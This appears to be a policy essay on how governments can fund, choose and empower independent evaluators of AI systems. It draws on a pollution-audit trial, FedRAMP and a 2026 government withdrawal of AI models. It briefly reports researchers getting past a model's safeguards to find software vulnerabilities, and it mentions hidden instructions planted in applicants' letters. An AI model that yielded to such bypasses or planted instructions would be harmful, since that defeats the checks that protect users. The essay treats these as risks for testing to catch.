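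Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% were over. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

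Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how much the readings normally vary, among factories in the new system. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for readings far above the limit. The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because part of it is due to a few extremely dirty factories in the old system.

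The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe an auditor paid by the fund if nobody checked the readings.

### Would the same system work for AI?

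Certificates and limits on repeat audits did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while factories chose and paid them, so a government should not expect a licence alone to keep AI evaluators honest. This lesson should carry over well because AI vendors, like factories, can shop for a lenient evaluator. Other parts of Gujarat's system would be harder to copy.

Random assignment needs many qualified evaluators. The study counted 42 audit firms in its first year, with more capacity than the new system needed. If only three firms can test an AI benefits system, each will probably know which of the others is checking its work, and may be lenient with a rival that will later check its work in turn.

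Having a second evaluator repeat a test is a useful check only when the test has a right answer. In Gujarat, each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard measurement method. An agency could check payslip cases in a similar way, by having a second evaluator rerun 20% of them on the same configuration. But two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a system explains its refusals clearly enough, because nobody has settled what counts as a pass. If their pay depended on agreeing, an evaluator who noticed a real fault could lose money for reporting it.

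Planting faults would avoid some of these problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work, an idea they take from forensic laboratories. For example, an agency could set its test copy to treat fortnightly wages as monthly and see whether the evaluator reports it. The agency would not need a second firm, and the right answer would not be in dispute. But this method shows only whether the evaluator finds the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

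Agencies also need to act on accurate reports. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to punish them. If an agency buys the product regardless of the evaluator's findings, the vendor has much less reason to fix the problems.

### A fund that pays and assigns

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar fund for AI, financed by mandatory fees from companies. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or without the right skills, but could not pick its own. The fund would pay as the evaluator completed agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that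 neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

They compare the fund with two existing American arrangements. Public companies pay fees to a board that oversees financial auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. The Gujarat trial is a much closer precedent, because the American fees pay for public oversight and American companies still choose their own financial auditors.

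For government purchases, a fund could take a small levy on each AI contract. A 1% levy on a $10 million contract would raise $100,000. Caseworkers need 1,000 hours to check 3,000 benefits cases, which at $50 an hour would use half of that money. The same levy on a $500,000 contract would raise only $5,000, enough to check about 300 cases and do nothing else. The fund would therefore have to spend according to risk, using levies from large contracts to subsidise tests of cheap systems that could do serious harm.

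A public fund that pays evaluators should cover computing as well as staff. Adan and colleagues consider evaluators with a grant to be in control of their own resources while the grant lasts, but consider evaluators who use a developer's free credits to be only partly in control, because the developer can withdraw the credits. Even an evaluator whose whole fee came from the fund could be unable to finish its work if the developer withdrew its free credits.

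A fund also creates new risks. Its administrator could favour established firms or take so long to assign an evaluator that agencies try to bypass the fund. Kalkar and colleagues recommend rotation or open competition, along with a yearly public audit, but nobody has built such a fund for AI.

### The case for letting vendors pay

A vendor can hire an evaluator before any agency has a budget, and several buyers can then use the same report. The vendor is also likely to give access sooner to an evaluator it hired than to one sent by a customer. Charging the vendor is fair too, since it profits from the product and usually knows the most about the risks.

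Even when the vendor pays the evaluator, the public may still bear the cost. A vendor selling to a government can include the evaluator's fee in its price, in which case taxpayers would be paying for an evaluator they did not choose.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong when the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

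One party can choose the evaluator and another can pay. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. An agency could do the same by naming the evaluator in its solicitation and requiring the winning bidder to pay a fixed fee.

Other safeguards reduce the evaluator's incentive to please the vendor. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company or has a close relative who does. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront, so that a client could not withhold the fee over a bad rating. The procuring agency should also require the vendor to disclose every evaluation it has commissioned of the product, so that the vendor cannot commission several and show only the best.

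### The new market for AI evaluators

American states have started to license AI evaluators, and Illinois has started to require audits. Most of these measures deal more with who may evaluate AI than with who should choose or pay the evaluator. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the state laws. The last row comes from a Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

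| Measure | What it does | What it offers a government buyer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods; nobody has to use one | A list of approved evaluators to choose from |
| California AB 1405, September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | A public record of who is in the business |
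| Connecticut HB 5222, May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, which assess systems voluntarily against state standards | Possibly a report on the product it wants to buy |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028, focused on catastrophic risk | Some evidence about the developer of the underlying model |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December | Perhaps some evidence about a developer's internal controls |

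None of these measures requires a government to have an AI system tested before buying it. The six companies in the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their auditors could do excellent work without checking how a system performs in a government use such as processing benefits applications.

Connecticut's pilot is the most relevant to a buyer because it assesses whole systems, not just the models inside them. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. Illinois's law has a similar weakness. Auditors must be financially independent of the developer, but the law also requires the developer to "retain a third party", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. An auditor that hopes to be retained again the next year has a reason to avoid writing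 a harsh report.

In California, the Government Operations Agency will designate the evaluators. The technology department that the state auditor criticised belongs to the same agency. If an IVO tested a system for another part of the governor's administration and found it unsafe, the administration would be both buying the system and deciding whether the IVO kept its status.

A state could make these schemes more useful without passing another law. Its solicitation for a benefits system could require a test by a designated IVO, with the state choosing which one.

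### A small world

The people who evaluate AI models often know the people who build them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. They quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. An evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a friend or possible future employer, even if a public fund pays for the evaluation.

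A ban on owning shares does not address friendships between evaluators and vendors' staff. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods as a way to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a competitor. A similar rule could stop an evaluator from testing a vendor's product and joining the vendor a month later. But if the rule is too strict, it will shrink the already small pool of evaluators, because few specialists will give up the chance of a much better-paid job.

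People with the same background may also worry about the same things. Evaluators who have spent years testing whether models can help with cyberattacks may be skilled at finding hidden instructions in an applicant's letter but not think to check how the system handles an applicant with two jobs. A benefits agency should therefore add people from outside this circle to the team, such as experienced caseworkers from another state and lawyers who handle benefit appeals. They are easier to find than AI specialists, and few of them hope to work for an AI company.

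## Should evaluators be able to stop a purchase?

Even if an evaluator has secure funding and no ties to the vendor, an agency can launch a system that failed its tests. Governments can make a negative report harder to ignore by giving the evaluator more power, ranging from giving private advice to vetoing the purchase. But each of these powers has a weakness that managers in a hurry can exploit.

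### The range of powers

| Power | How it works | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The evaluator tells the project's managers what it found | The managers keep the findings to themselves, as the Phoenix executives did with Gartner's |
| Published report | The public and other buyers can read the findings | The agency publishes after launch, or releases a summary too vague to act on |
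| Report to the legislature | Lawmakers who control the budget receive the findings | The agency puts the system into use first, or lawmakers pay for it anyway |
| Comply or explain | The agency must fix each fault or give its reasons in writing | The agency promises action without a date |
| Named signature | One official must accept the risk in writing | Managers find a more willing official, or keep renewing a temporary approval |
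| Veto | The system cannot go live until the evaluator agrees | The agency calls the launch a pilot, or the evaluator never uses the power |

Private advice works well early in a project, because managers are more open with an adviser who will not embarrass them, but it is a poor safeguard near launch. A published report reaches people outside the project, but it can protect people only if it comes out before the go-live decision. DOT&E reports to Congress before full production for the same reason.

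How well a duty to comply or explain works depends on what counts as an explanation. Suppose an evaluator finds that a benefits assistant misreads fortnightly pay in 4% of cases, and the agency replies that staff will receive more training. The training will not help if caseworkers never see the payslip. The agency should have to name the person responsible, give a date for the fix and publish its reply beside the finding before launch.

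An official who must sign has a strong reason to read the report, because they may have to defend the decision later. Requiring a signature works badly if the signer also wants the system, which is the problem with letting chief AI officers waive tests under the White House's rules. When the usual official will not sign, a superior can, as Marilyn Tavenner did for HealthCare.gov. That is reasonable if the superior has read the evidence.

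A veto is formally the strongest power an evaluator can have, but it has little effect if the evaluator doesn't use it. California's technology department had the power to end projects but left it unused for years.

### How security authorisation works

US federal agencies have a procedure for computer security that comes close to a veto. Staff rate a system by how much damage a breach could do, then choose protections to match. An assessor tests the protections and reports the weaknesses in writing. A senior official reads the report and either refuses to let the system run or signs an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

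The official can also attach conditions and an expiry date. For example, the official could authorise a benefits assistant for six months in two offices, provided that the vendor encrypts its logs by March. An expiry date is useful because the system has to stop unless someone renews the authorisation. Without an expiry date, an evaluator who finds a new fault has to persuade officials to switch off a system that people use every day.

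There seems to be no public count of the systems these officials delay or refuse, so the best evidence comes from individual cases, mostly ones that went wrong. One case involves the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the GSA office that reviews cloud services for the whole government. The Obama administration created it so that agencies could share one security review instead of each doing their own. The vendor hires and pays an approved assessor, and FedRAMP reviews the results. An official at each agency still decides whether to use the product.

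### The review that came too late

ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They started with the email service, but even for that they never got the detail they wanted.

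A former reviewer said two assessors Microsoft had hired told FedRAMP privately that they could not get all the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. A new director restarted it in 2024. The second team could examine only two of the many services in the package, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report warning agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High.

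FedRAMP's rules had allowed agencies to use the product during the review, so each new customer made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse authorization. Microsoft could keep selling without producing the diagrams. A ban on new customers until it produced them would have given Microsoft a much stronger reason to cooperate. The ban would also have had a drawback, since the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres.

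Slow reviews encourage agencies to look for ways to avoid them. FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews under its standards. GAO found that some of these reviews were poor, and FedRAMP authorised many of the products even though details were missing.

### FedRAMP after the cuts

In July 2024 the White House told FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews, including reviews of complex encryption. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* reports that the same policy also aimed to expand the list of authorised products rapidly through new routes to approval and more automation. Doing both would have required more staff. Instead, the Trump administration cut the programme to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. FedRAMP has since reported record numbers of authorisations.

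GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. This division of work would be sensible if agencies had the staff to study the information, but they often do not. Former FedRAMP workers call the programme a rubber stamp, while GSA says its reforms have strengthened oversight.

*Agentic AI in Government Innovation* objects that FedRAMP settles questions of risk before agencies understand how they will use a product. An authorisation can show that an AI assistant protects applicants' payslips from hackers, but not that it reads them correctly. An agency that treats the authorisation as general approval may skip the accuracy test, which matters most to applicants.

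### How Washington withdrew a model

In June 2026 the federal government used a much stronger power, this time over AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

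Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that this was the first known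 shutdown of its kind.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

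Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane notes that the department's letter set no criteria for doing so.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that these rules fit poorly when the supposed export is answers a model has not yet written. The government had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

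### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. After Anthropic's models became unavailable, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. A company that has seen a competitor lose its newest product is unlikely to treat such a request as optional.

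The Center for American Progress leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

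However, neither existing law nor the order requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. Commerce acted against two models already on sale, and OpenAI accepted a request. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* describes the government's benchmark as a good foundation for reviewing models but criticizes the review as not binding enough.

"Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated these two companies, but the arrangement lacks the published criteria and way to appeal that protect applicants for a normal licence. Conner accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule them. Those safeguards would also help agencies plan for a model's withdrawal.

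Agencies and other customers got no notice in June. An office that had built its benefits assistant on Fable 5 would have lost the model on a Friday and waited until 1 July to get it back. Spencer Fane advises customers to require migration plans and tested backups in their contracts.

### What can a buyer learn from a secret test?

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the government refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

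This secrecy matters to buyers because taking part in the tests may become a selling point. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that an agency could make participation a condition of bidding, or give extra credit to vendors that took part. Extra credit may have more effect at first, because it changes vendors' behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement.

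Yet Tillipman points out that "covered" is a warning about a model's abilities, not an approval. A model gets the label for being good at hacking, so a buyer can't learn from the label whether the safeguards work. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that makers of models that anyone can download don't know whether they can submit them, and fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" ones.

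An existing source of evidence for buyers also became less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, arguing that its reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

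The halt was either partial or temporary. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It includes a chart of how often several models could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, with margins of error so that a buyer can see which differences might be due to chance. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and one report does not show that CAISI is free to publish unfavorable findings about American ones.

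Tillipman proposes publishing the method and the standard while keeping the test questions and threat details secret. Approved outside assessors would run the tests, and the NSA would contribute classified information without controlling the result. This is a good compromise and is close to how NIST already tests face recognition. A benefits agency would still need its own test.

### When is a delay worth it?

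Suppose a benefits agency expects a new AI assistant to save $8 million a year. The evaluator warns that a fault in the assistant will wrongly cut off benefits to 3,000 families in its first six months. The agency estimates the harm at $2,500 per family, or $7.5 million in total. Repairing the fault would take six months, and delaying the launch that long would forgo $4 million in savings.

Let p be the chance that the evaluator is right. Launching now causes an expected harm of p × $7.5 million, and waiting costs $4 million in either case. Delay pays when:

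p × 7.5 > 4, so p > 4 / 7.5 = 53%

The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances.

| Situation | Delay pays when the chance that the evaluator is right exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original case | 53% |
| 100 families also lose their homes, which the agency values at $75,000 each | 27% |
| The agency detects the fault and switches the assistant off after one month | 87% |
| The agency counts only the $2 million of harm that falls on its own budget | Never |

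Losing a home is much harder to put right than a late payment. Counting lost homes doubles the harm to $15 million and halves the chance needed to justify a delay. The $75,000 is a guess at what a home is worth to a family, so an agency should check whether a higher figure would change its decision.

If the agency can switch the assistant off after a month, early use causes $1.25 million in harm and saves about $670,000, a net loss of about $580,000. This loss is small compared with the $4 million the agency would save if the evaluator were wrong. But Michigan's software made false accusations for almost two years, so an agency should count on switching a system off quickly only if it has tested its monitoring.

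The last row is the best argument for giving someone outside the agency a say. If families bear $5.5 million of the harm and the agency bears $2 million, the agency saves money by launching even when it knows the evaluator is right.

The decision also depends on how often the evaluator's warnings are right. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and an evaluator warns about 90% of the faulty systems and 20% of the sound ones. It gives 18 correct warnings and 16 false ones, so its warnings are right 53% of the time, very close to the break-even point in the original case. If it warned about 40% of the sound systems, its warnings would be right only 36% of the time. The agency should then launch despite a warning in the original case, but still wait if families could lose their homes.

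The share of faulty systems matters just as much. If half of benefits systems were faulty, close to the rate DOT&E found for weapons, the first evaluator's warnings would be right 82% of the time. An agency should therefore not dismiss a warning just because the evaluator sometimes raises false alarms.

A short pause is often the best choice. Suppose the evaluator has a 50% chance of being right, and one more month of testing would settle the question. Launching now has an expected value of $250,000, and a six-month delay has a value of zero. Testing for a month and then launching only if the system is sound has an expected value of about $1.67 million, minus the cost of the test.

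### The case against a veto

A veto can keep a useful system from the people who need it. Evaluators get the blame for approving a bad system but rarely for delaying a good one, so they may ask for more tests than they need. A deadline would help. The evaluator could pause a launch for up to 30 days, after which the decision would pass to a named official outside the programme office. Days spent waiting for documents from the vendor should not count, or the vendor could use up the 30 days by withholding them.

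Officials may also use the evaluator's approval to avoid responsibility. If a system needs that approval, a manager can stop looking for faults and later point out that the system passed. Something similar happened with GCC High. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the work of the assessor and the Justice Department, while other agencies took Justice's approval as a sign that the product was safe. To prevent this, the evaluator should be able to block a launch, but an official should still have to sign for any launch that goes ahead.

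The most serious objection to a veto is that it gives vendors and agencies a reason to pressure the evaluator, which they wouldn't need to do if they could ignore its advice. Microsoft's representative urged the Justice Department to "throw around our weight" to get GCC High authorised, according to a Justice official, and the department's chief information officer kept pressing FedRAMP to finish. An evaluator under such pressure may soften its findings to avoid a fight over the decision.

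Separating the finding from the decision would reduce that pressure. The evaluator would publish its finding first, and a senior official could then overrule the pause if they published their reasons. Vendors would still lobby the official, but the finding would already be public. FedRAMP did part of this when it attached a frank report to its authorisation, though the public learned of its doubts only from journalists.

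An absolute veto makes most sense when the harm is hard to reverse and the test has a clear pass mark. If the contract allows an AI assistant to wrongly end benefits in no more than one case in 1,000, and it does so in one case in 50, no official should be able to launch it. If evaluators disagree about whether the assistant's letters are clear enough, a pause and a published reply are enough.
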